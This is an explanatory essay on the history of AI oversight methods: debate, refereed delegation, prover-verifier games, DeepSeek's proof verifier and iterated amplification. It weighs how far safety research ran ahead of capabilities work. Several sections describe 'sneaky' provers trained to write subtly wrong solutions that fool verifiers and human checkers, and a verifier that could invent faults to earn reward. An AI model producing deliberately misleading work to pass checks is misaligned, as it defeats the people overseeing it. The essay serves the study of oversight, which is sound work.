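Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved this equivalence in 1981. Their "alternating" machines switch between checking whether some choice works and checking whether every choice works, as Alice's and Bob's turns do. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian used two competing provers with a polynomial-time verifier and needed fewer rounds for PSPACE than standard interactive proofs do, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), Canetti, Linder and Wagaman trace the use of two provers, one of them honest, to a 1988 paper that Feige co-wrote.

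Irving and his co-authors acknowledge a general debt to complexity theory but no specific one. Their abstract introduces the PSPACE result as "an analogy to complexity theory", and the proof takes only two sentences because it relies on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook. They cite neither the 1981 paper nor the 1997 one. Christiano had done his doctorate in a computer science theory group, so the most likely explanation is that alternation had become too familiar to need a citation, as Merton would have predicted.

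### Disputes about outsourced computation

In 2011 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum applied competing provers to the practical problem of checking a calculation that a company has outsourced because it is too big for its own computers. With refereed delegation, the company pays two providers to run the calculation and needs only one of them to be honest. It accepts the result if the two match, and if they differ, it acts as referee and finds where the two calculations diverged.

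Suppose the calculation has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. The providers agree about the starting state but disagree about the final one, because one of them made an error at step 700,000. In each round, the referee asks both for the state at the midpoint of the stretch still in dispute.

| Round | State compared after step | Do the providers agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
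| 2 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 1 |

After 20 rounds the referee has found the step where the disagreement begins. It runs that step itself and rejects the provider who got it wrong. A calculation twice as long would need only one more round.

The referee doesn't have to read the providers' whole memory each time. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that each provider sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the state, and that once the search is over, one of them sends a log of the memory used in the disputed step. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) organizes the hashes in a tree and explains, as the PSPACE argument does, that the search succeeds because two agents who disagree about the whole must disagree about at least one of its parts.

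Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, built a market on this idea six months before the debate paper came out. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers, which normally all repeat every calculation, so calculations have to be small. In their system, TrueBit, one party solves a large task for a fee and anybody can challenge the result. The dispute narrows to a smaller part of the calculation each round, and the network's computers judge it. *Security and Privacy on Blockchain* (2019) describes such games as a very recent development and names Arbitrum as another example. Canetti and colleagues report that one of the protocols from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's work is now in commercial use as well, and gives competing agents a financial reason to be truthful.

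TrueBit's designers also ran into a difficulty that Irving's team expected in training. If solvers are nearly always honest, nobody earns anything by looking for errors, so people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable. Teutsch and Reitwießner's design occasionally forces a solver to submit a wrong answer and offers a large reward to whoever catches it. Irving and colleagues feared that two debaters would learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that had gone back to lying. They suggested training against a pool of earlier opponents, though they didn't know whether that would always work.

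Refereed delegation and TrueBit are both older than the debate paper, so they can't have come from it. The debate paper cites neither, yet it contains the same search. One of its examples is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after n rounds the judge tests a single number.

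In 2025, Canetti and colleagues published a more general version of this, which adds up the values of any function over an exponentially large set. They cite the debate paper but call its methods and goals "very different" from their own, and trace their work to refereed delegation. The goals do differ, since Canetti and colleagues want to find out which of two AI models makes better predictions, for example about how proteins interact, when checking a single prediction takes an expensive experiment. With two competing provers, one experiment can be enough. But their method for sums is nearly the same as the one for counting primes.

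On the oversight side, Brown-Cohen and colleagues credited Feige and Kilian in 2023, but not Chandra's team or refereed delegation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) credits all three. The two literatures were therefore citing each other by 2025, long after each had its own version of the search. Both inherited the search from complexity theory, where proofs about PSPACE had used the midpoint trick for decades.

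The earlier systems depend on a referee who can run the disputed step, which is easy when the step is a machine instruction. The engineer with the hundred-page design document has nothing to run and must judge whether a sentence about a valve is true.

### Multi-agent debate

In May 2023 two teams published methods called debate that were meant to make language models more accurate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of ChatGPT answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own. Most of the tests used three copies and two rounds.

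| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One copy that criticizes its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Multi-agent debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

The gain in arithmetic is large. The four-point lead over voting in school mathematics could easily be due to chance, because it was measured on 100 problems and each figure has a margin of almost four points.

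The copies in this procedure work toward a consensus, with no winner and no judge. Du and colleagues found that the copies sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it to one another. The design therefore does little to help an overseer who can't check the result. If every copy has missed the valve on page 12, their agreement makes the engineer more confident in a bad answer.

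Du's team named as an inspiration Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, a 1980s book that describes a mind as a crowd of simple agents. They compared their method mainly with majority voting and self-criticism, which capabilities researchers were already using. They also called the 2018 debate paper "most similar to our work" and noted that its judges are human. Team member Igor Mordatch had co-written three papers that the 2018 paper cites, so this is not an independent rediscovery. Still, the procedure takes nothing from the 2018 design except perhaps its name. Somebody who knew only Minsky's book and majority voting could have invented it once chatbots were good enough to criticize each other.

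*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original. The researchers had noticed that a model asked to reconsider its own answer tends to stick to it, even when it's wrong, so they gave it an opponent. One copy of the model argued the affirmative side, another was told to disagree, and a judge, also a language model, decided when the debate had reached a solution. On 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26% to 37%. GPT-4 scored 51% without debate.

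They even tried a judge weaker than the debaters. Human raters scored the resulting translations from 1 to 5.

| Debaters | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 3.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13b (weaker) | 3.47 |
| Vicuna-13b | GPT-3.5 | 3.25 |
| Vicuna-13b | Vicuna-13b | 3.20 |

Strong debaters with a weak judge did better than weak debaters with a strong judge, a result an oversight researcher would like. But it may only mean that stronger models write better translations, regardless of the judge.

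So multi-agent debate can have opponents or a weaker judge, but neither team gave its debaters an incentive to win. Liang and colleagues created their opponents by prompting alone, so no model learned from winning, and the negative side had to disagree even if the affirmative side was right. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, and training rewards whichever of them convinces the judge. Liang's team explained their method as a remedy for failed self-criticism, a problem that would have existed without oversight research.

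Researchers are still working on multi-agent debate, but with more doubts. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) cites Minsky, Liang's team, and a paper called "If multi-agent debate is the answer, what is the question?"

### Human judgement as a black box

The oversight programme has also contributed to theoretical computer science. The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. This assumption hides a serious weakness, because an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to answer a lie that took very few to construct.

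In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate, after the doubly-efficient interactive proofs that theorists had developed for outsourced computation. In one version, one debater writes out all its reasoning, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, each debater needs about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

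Brown-Cohen's team also gave a reason to prefer two provers to one. A theorem from the early 1990s, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. The theorem depends on a precise mathematical description of the whole computation. No such description exists for a person's judgement, which a protocol can only treat as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The team pointed out that the theorem becomes false when the computation consults a black box. Debate still works, because the judge only has to consult the box about the step in dispute. Complexity theorists had known about the black-box problem since 1994, but people who check machine instructions had little reason to treat human judgement as the black box.

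The 2023 paper also answered a question that Irving's team had left open. The halving search fails when steps involve chance, because Alice can choose unlikely outcomes that each look plausible alone and together produce the conclusion she wants. Under the new protocol, Alice states the probability of each outcome. Each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of their sum determines the outcome. If either debater picks at random, the other can't control the result.

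For example, Alice might exclude a study from a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, and say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

The guarantee holds only if small shifts in people's judgements can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. A number K measures this sensitivity, and the number of judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Presumably nobody would run it that way, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the obstacle can be overcome than as a practical method.

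Doubly-efficient debate also covers only arguments that a person could check by reading in full. This leaves out the hardest cases, including the tangled arguments that honest debaters lost to in OpenAI's physics experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* takes up that problem.

Two papers from 2026 take the theory further into ordinary computer science. *Debate is efficient with your time* builds on work on circuit size and communication complexity, as well as on the earlier debate papers. *How to Avoid Debate* returns to a single prover and extends doubly-efficient proofs to computations that query a black box. It names doubly-efficient debate as its closest relative. Without the oversight programme, complexity theorists might still have studied such computations, but they would have needed another reason to do so.

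### Training the debaters

Debate also needed a way to produce skilled debaters. The method came from capabilities research, where DeepMind's AlphaZero had become superhuman at Go and chess by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero as a debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. Even a novice can tell who won a game by counting the score at the end.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in ordinary language, a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument out of thousands of possible ones. If both debaters have learned by self-play to choose their strongest points, that line should indicate how the others would have gone. People can judge who won,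 or a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF.

The 2018 experiment tested only a small part of this. Two players saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Some of the gain probably comes from showing informative pixels, since the baseline used random ones. The experiment also involved no humans, and the players hadn't learned to debate but found their moves by search, with full access to the judge.

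The theory behind debate did not depend on scalable oversight research. The PSPACE result was already 37 years old in 2018, and researchers working on refereed delegation had applied the halving search to real computers by 2011. Without Irving's team, anyone who wanted a protocol for two untrusted experts could still have taken one from either literature.

Nobody else seems to have proposed training models by self-play to inform a human judge who knows less than they do. The delegation researchers' work involved neither learning nor human judgement. Canetti and colleagues used two provers to assess black-box models in 2025, and say they were the first to do so. Du's and Liang's teams used language models but didn't train them to win debates.

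Capabilities researchers might eventually have trained models to debate without the 2018 paper. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), a paper on multi-agent debate, cites work on preparing models for debate through "self-debate reinforcement learning". This suggests that such training would have come perhaps five to eight years later. Its purpose would probably have been to raise scores on questions with known answers, which a program can mark without a human judge. Scalable oversight research has a longer lead in using debate with human judges, its original purpose, but the value of that lead depends on whether honest debaters can reliably beat dishonest ones when people are judging.

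## Training models to give checkable answers

Debate relies on a second expert to expose flaws in the first expert's argument. A judge doesn't need the second expert if the first has to supply evidence that is easy to test. Computer scientists were already requiring programs to supply such evidence in the 1980s, so the principle didn't come from scalable oversight research. The field may have contributed checkability training, which teaches a model to supply such evidence.

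### Evidence from programs

Suppose a program reports that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60. Anyone can confirm that 12 divides both numbers, but perhaps a larger number does too. A certifying algorithm settles this by also returning two integers, here −2 and 3, such that

$$(-2)\times 84 + 3\times 60 = 12$$

Some algorithms return a proof that their answer is correct. For example, a program that gives 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 can also return the equation 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 12 and can't be larger. A checker can confirm the equation, and that 12 divides both numbers, with a few multiplications and without trusting the program. Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and their colleagues built such algorithms into LEDA, a software library, in the 1990s, after one of its programs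 had given wrong answers.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking in 1989. Their checker tests a program's answer by running the program on related questions, so it needs no certificate. If a program answers that two networks have different shapes, the checker secretly picks one, shuffles the names of its nodes, and runs the program to see whether it reports that the result has the same shape as the first network. If the original answer was wrong, the program can only guess which network was picked, because shuffled copies of the two look alike.

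In 1997 George Necula published proof-carrying code, a method in which the sender of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, such as not accessing other programs' memory. Finding the proof may be hard, but the recipient's computer can check it quickly and automatically.

*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) belongs to the same tradition. Its checker may pose random challenges but must never reject a correct result from an honest prover. The paper also notes that some general-purpose protocols may make the prover work longer than the calculation itself would take, so making a result checkable could already mean extra work for an honest prover.

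In all this work, a person chose the form of the evidence and proved that it was sufficient. Nobody knows how to do that for the engineer's hundred-page design document. If the prover and the checker are both neural networks, training might produce a useful form of evidence that nobody specified. But a checker trained on examples can have blind spots, and usually nobody can prove that it is sound, so researchers have to test it by attacking it.

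### The verifier commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between two neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering yes-or-no questions correctly. The prover, which is more powerful, is rewarded whenever the verifier says "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their rewards therefore align when the right answer is "yes", but when it's "no", the prover is rewarded for misleading the verifier.

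Whether the two players learn anything useful depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders, looking for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own.

| Order of play | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy | It adopts the rule "always give this answer" and learns nothing about checking |
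| The prover commits first, then the verifier, and the question comes last | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Both commit together, and the question comes last | The verifier may ignore the prover, and neither can fix this alone |
| The verifier commits first, and the question comes later | Nothing: every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol |

The second failure follows from the way the game scores the prover. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose that half the right answers are "yes" and that the prover's messages give the truth away. A verifier that responds to them might put "yes" at 99% in the true cases and 1% in the false ones, so the prover's average loss is

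$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln 0.99) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln 0.01) \approx 2.31$$

If the messages are useless, the verifier can do no better than answer 50% every time, and the loss is only −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A prover that commits first therefore does best by sending useless messages. If the verifier commits first, it can require evidence that it can test, and the prover's best response is to provide that evidence whenever it exists.

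Solving the verifier-first game takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments Anil and colleagues trained both networks as if they moved at the same time, then tested whether the result was robust. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When there wasn't one, it sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

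The researchers then froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. Even so, 99% of its "yes" answers were right. In the same test, a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover got none of its "yes" answers right. The engineer would like a similar model that directs her to pages 12 and 87 and leaves her to judge what she finds there.

All four researchers were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a research centre. Canadian public bodies and the institute's sponsors funded their work. They wanted to know when people can trust machine learning in high-stakes uses, and hoped to help people deal safely with powerful systems that can't be trusted.

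Interactive proofs inspired the game Anil and colleagues designed, and their section on related work discusses the 2018 debate paper and a 2020 progress report on debate by Beth Barnes and Christiano. They say their approach differs from that of Irving's team because it uses one prover and tries to discover forms of proof, whereas Irving's team expected the contest itself to provide robustness. They had read the oversight work, so they didn't rediscover the idea independently. But they could have built the same game without it, from a complexity theory textbook and existing methods for training competing networks, and they would still have had a reason to.

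### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to written solutions in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024). They worked in a group called Superalignment Games. Leike, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards took part, and all three had also worked on Lightman's paper about step labels.

The team began by using reinforcement learning to train a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. This made the model more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, tackled each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

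Their remedy alternates between two models from the GPT-4 family:

1. Train a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier provers.
2. Tell a large prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reward it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the first role and with incorrect ones in the second.
3. Add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the next verifier's training data, and start again.

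The first sneaky solutions were poor. One solution to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade were left was a rambling discussion of the word "lemonade". By the third round, the errors were harder to see. In one problem, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution adds the areas correctly, gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each.

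If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, a verifier can also learn to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness before persuasiveness, a tiny classifier could easily tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout training. A reward that penalized every solution less convincing than average, correct or not, worked better, and by the last round the classifier's accuracy was close to chance.

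The size of the verifier mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. With a ten-thousandth of the budget, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the two were the same size, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. The researchers acknowledge that better settings might have fixed both problems.

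Soundness has a narrower meaning here than in the classical theory, where a verifier must resist every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues require the verifier to resist only provers of the same kind as the helpful one. Cryptographers had already relaxed this requirement in a similar way. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes "argument systems", which must be sound only against provers with limited computing power.

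For neural networks, even the weaker property has to be estimated. To do this, the team trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget resisted the new provers for as long as the attacks lasted. Verifiers with a thousandth of the budget could still be fooled until the fifth round.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

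Solutions that a small model can easily check may still be hard for people to check, so Kirchner's team gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. The team collected 15,983 judgements.

OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as when judging those from less heavily trained models. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and by the end they judged them as accurately as the starting model's.

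The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". According to OpenAI, the helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy from training as the other model did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their final accuracies at 60% and 80%, which would mean that the starting model scored about 40%.

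The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. People's accuracy on them fell as training went on, which suggests that errors designed to fool a small model can also fool a person. But this result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. The team warns that the study may be flawed.

Checkability training also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions already marked as correct or incorrect. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on such problems will also write clearly about problems that nobody can mark. The engineer would be relying on this, but it is untested, since they trained on only one set of school mathematics questions.

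The paper cites debate, iterated amplification, Bowman's work on scalable oversight, and the classic papers on interactive proofs. It credits Anil's team with being the first to connect the game to alignment. Boaz Barak gave feedback on drafts. He is a complexity theorist who co-wrote the textbook that Anil's team cites for interactive proofs.

Kirchner's team suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and having another translate the result into a readable solution. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, tried this in 2026. Their solver's accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. Their own version of Kirchner's method scored only 22.3%, though they concede that this may be partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

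Kim and Lee give the standard oversight motive, but they ran no tests on people. They judged from samples that the translated solutions had become shorter and better organized. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also focuses on human checkers, and it accounts for the fact that they make mistakes, which most earlier work had ignored.

### Merlin, Morgana and self-proving models

Interpretability researchers had devised a similar game by June 2022. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, by Wäldchen and colleagues, describes a game with three players. Arthur classifies an image after seeing only selected features. Merlin picks features to help him answer correctly, and Morgana picks features to mislead him. If Arthur does well with Merlin and isn't misled by Morgana, the features Merlin picks must carry real information about the class.

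Wäldchen's team wanted explanations with guarantees, because formal methods for analysing neural networks can take exponential time. They borrowed the structure of their game from interactive proofs and cited the same textbook as Anil's team. Their paper came out ten months after Anil's, so they could have seen it. Still, their interest in interpretability was enough to lead them to a game with a deceptive prover two years before OpenAI's paper.

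Complexity theorists then began working on the subject themselves. In May 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues published a method for training self-proving models, which have to convince a verifier that each answer is correct. Goldwasser had helped to invent interactive proofs in the 1980s, and one of the colleagues, Guy Rothblum, had worked on refereed delegation. The team tested the method on finding greatest common divisors, using the same kind of certificate as in the example of 84 and 60.

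This was two months before Kirchner's paper, so Amit's work can't have come from it. But Amit's team specified the verifier by hand, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out, so their method works only where somebody already knows what a valid proof looks like. In that respect it is closer to certifying algorithms than to Kirchner's small verifier, which had to learn to judge ordinary written solutions.

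### DeepSeek's proof checker

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) is a stronger sign that capabilities research would have arrived at this idea without scalable oversight research. It starts from a limit of the approach DeepSeek had used for R1. Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't penalize bad reasoning that reaches them, and it doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

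Shao and colleagues trained a verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these as 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors, or 0 for a failure. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict the score. If it predicted s′ and the experts gave s, its reward was

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

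A verifier could earn the full reward this way by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore added a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults exist and justify the score, and trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. After they included the meta-verifier's ratings in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Some increase was to be expected, because the verifier was being trained to raise those same ratings.

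The last model to train was the one that writes proofs. After each proof it also has to assess its own work, and its reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table assumes that m is 1 whenever the model scores itself accurately.

| Verifier's score | Model's score for itself | Reward |
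|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek's model gets some reward if it admits that its proof has failed, and none if it claims that the failed proof is correct. DeepSeek had a practical reason for this, because a model that overlooks its own errors can't correct them. An oversight researcher might choose the same reward to encourage honesty.

As the proofs improved, people needed more time to find the faults. The team had the verifier examine each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it found. A proof scored 1 if these checks found no genuine fault. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

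The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. Producing the proofs took a lot of computation, because for each problem the system began with 64 candidates, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

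None of the paper's 18 references concerns scalable oversight or interactive proofs.

| | Interactive proofs | Debate (2018) | Anil's game (2021) | Kirchner's game (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Shao and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Kim and Lee | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of the team may still have known this work. Zhihong Shao, one of the four main contributors, had worked close to the oversight literature, having co-written a 2024 paper on splitting up model-written programs so that people could repair them more easily. Its lead author, Jiaxin Wen, later led Anthropic's work on coherent labels, and Kirchner and colleagues cite the 2024 paper. But each part of DeepSeek's method addresses a problem that anyone training a model to write proofs would face, and the DeepSeek paper's account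 is complete without any outside influence.

DeepSeek's method differs from OpenAI's in ways that matter to people reading the proofs. It has no sneaky prover, and its verifier isn't weaker than the model that writes the proofs. In the final system, one model does both jobs. In Kirchner's experiments at OpenAI, a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow.

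Kirchner's team at OpenAI had also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no assigned role, and then retraining the verifier on the results. DeepSeek's loop is very similar. In OpenAI's version, the verifier became more robust, but a small and possibly flawed pilot found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions. DeepSeek's proofs may still be readable, since the instructions call for proofs that are easy to follow. But the mathematicians graded them for correctness, and there was no comparison of how easily less expert readers could find the mistakes.

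DeepSeek went further than the oversight team in another respect. Kirchner's verifier learned from problems with known answers, while DeepSeek's assesses proofs without a reference solution and helps to label its own training data. Shao and colleagues say this kind of checking is particularly important for open problems, which have no known solution to compare against. So capabilities researchers had run into a form of the oversight problem on their own, at least in mathematics.

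### The "universal verifier"

In August 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was developing a "universal verifier". According to its unnamed source, the tool automatically checked the quality of a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The press linked the tool to GPT-5, and some commentators thought it came from Kirchner's paper.

OpenAI claims progress on hallucinations, instruction following and sycophancy in its system card for GPT-5, but a company could make such progress without a universal verifier. The reported description of the verifier would also fit DeepSeek's, which has no sneaky prover or weaker checker. Unless OpenAI confirms that its tool came out of the 2024 work, the report is no reason to give the oversight programme credit for GPT-5.

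### Sixteen months, or longer for human readers

The lead depends on which part of the method one counts.

| Part of the method | OpenAI's oversight team | Earliest work elsewhere | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned verifier facing a prover that may lie | July 2024 | August 2021 (Anil's team) | None |
| A model trained to prove its answers to a fixed checker | – | May 2024 (Amit's team) | None |
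| A verifier and a language model that improve each other in rounds | July 2024 | November 2025 (DeepSeek) | 16 months |
| A much weaker verifier, with tests on people | July 2024 | No clear case | Over two years so far |

The sixteen-month lead is probably a slight overestimate. Shao and colleagues say that DeepMind's gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad had already shown that language models can verify complex proofs. If DeepMind used a similar method, the lead shrinks to about a year. Part of that year may also reflect the wait for models good enough to judge proofs, which DeepSeek needed but Kirchner's work on school mathematics did not.

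Commercial developers have their own reasons to want readable output. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, and that rewarding it for sticking to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted this small legibility tax to please users. But the reward counted words in the right language, and a solution written entirely in English can still contain an error that is hard to notice, such as an invalid division.

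Software companies will probably want to know whether their customers can find errors in model-written code, and tests like Kirchner's would be a natural way to find out. A reasonable guess is that the oversight programme is two to four years ahead on this part. Its most distinctive result is that training against a small model also helped people check answers. This surprised Kirchner's team, and nobody could have discovered it from the verifier's scores alone.

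## Iterated amplification and expert iteration: two groups, one training loop

Of the six ideas, iterated amplification has the closest counterpart in capabilities research. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became better at Go than any person or earlier program without studying human games. Within about a day, Christiano compared its training loop with a nearly identical one he had been developing for safety reasons since 2014, in a post titled *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Researchers who use the loop today mostly credit DeepMind and a team at University College London, which seems fair given the evidence.

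### Improve, then imitate

In both schemes, a slow procedure uses the model to find better answers than the model gives on its own, and training the model on those answers makes the procedure better too. If Mₙ is the model after n rounds, both schemes aim for

$$M_{n+1} \approx \text{Improve}(M_n)$$

The model gets better as long as each round of improvement gains more than the imitation loses.

| | Iterated amplification | Expert iteration |
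|---|---|---|
| Improve | A person splits a question into parts, puts them to copies of the model, and combines the replies | A search program looks many moves ahead, using the model to decide which moves to explore |
| Imitate | The model learns to give the combined answer directly | The model learns to choose the search program's move directly |
| Repeat | The person now has better copies to consult | The search now has a better guide |
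| What counts as better | The person's judgement | The rules of the game |

In October 2016 Christiano gave a small example in *Capability amplification*. A model can't say whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance will dissolve in a litre. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. If the model learns to give that answer directly, somebody can use it as one step in answering a harder question.

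Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration with the board game Hex. They trained a neural network to imitate a search program that plays out 10,000 simulated games from a position, concentrating on the moves that have done well so far. Then they used the network to steer the search. The steered search won 97% of its games against the original. Steering halved the search's speed, but the original search with twice as many simulated games would have won only 56% of its games against the 10,000-game version. After more rounds of imitation and steering, the network could beat the search programs from earlier in training without using any search itself.

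AlphaGo Zero used the same loop on Go, with 1,600 search steps per move. Anthony and colleagues estimated that its training used about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs.

### Judging without a score

A simulated game of Hex or Go always ends with a winner, even if both sides play at random, so if the network has picked up a bad habit, losses in the search can reveal it. There is no comparable check when a person combines the model's replies. If the model is wrong about sugar and the person doesn't notice, the next model learns the mistake.

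Such errors can build up. Suppose each answer depends on three others, each independently right 95% of the time. All three are then right only 86% of the time. If the model learns to give answers of that quality, and each answer in the next round depends on three of them, the figure falls to 63%. People may catch some of the errors, but somebody has to show that they catch enough.

A commenter on Christiano's post raised this difference. Someone evidently involved in the 2018 amplification experiments replied, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running the experiments.

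In one of those experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the model a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would end up after as many as 64 shuffles. Such a question splits easily, because 64 shuffles are the same as 32 followed by another 32. The model learned this and four other tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, so the errors didn't grow uncontrollably. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the hand-coded program that stood in for a person always split the questions correctly, so the experiments tested the loop's stability under much easier conditions than if a person had split them.

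Christiano wanted to do without a score because he thought no score could capture what people want. In 2016 he gave "pick the winning move" as an example of the simple goals he didn't want powerful systems to pursue. In his post on AlphaGo Zero, he argued that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't keep a system's aims intact, but that letting a well-meaning system think for longer might.

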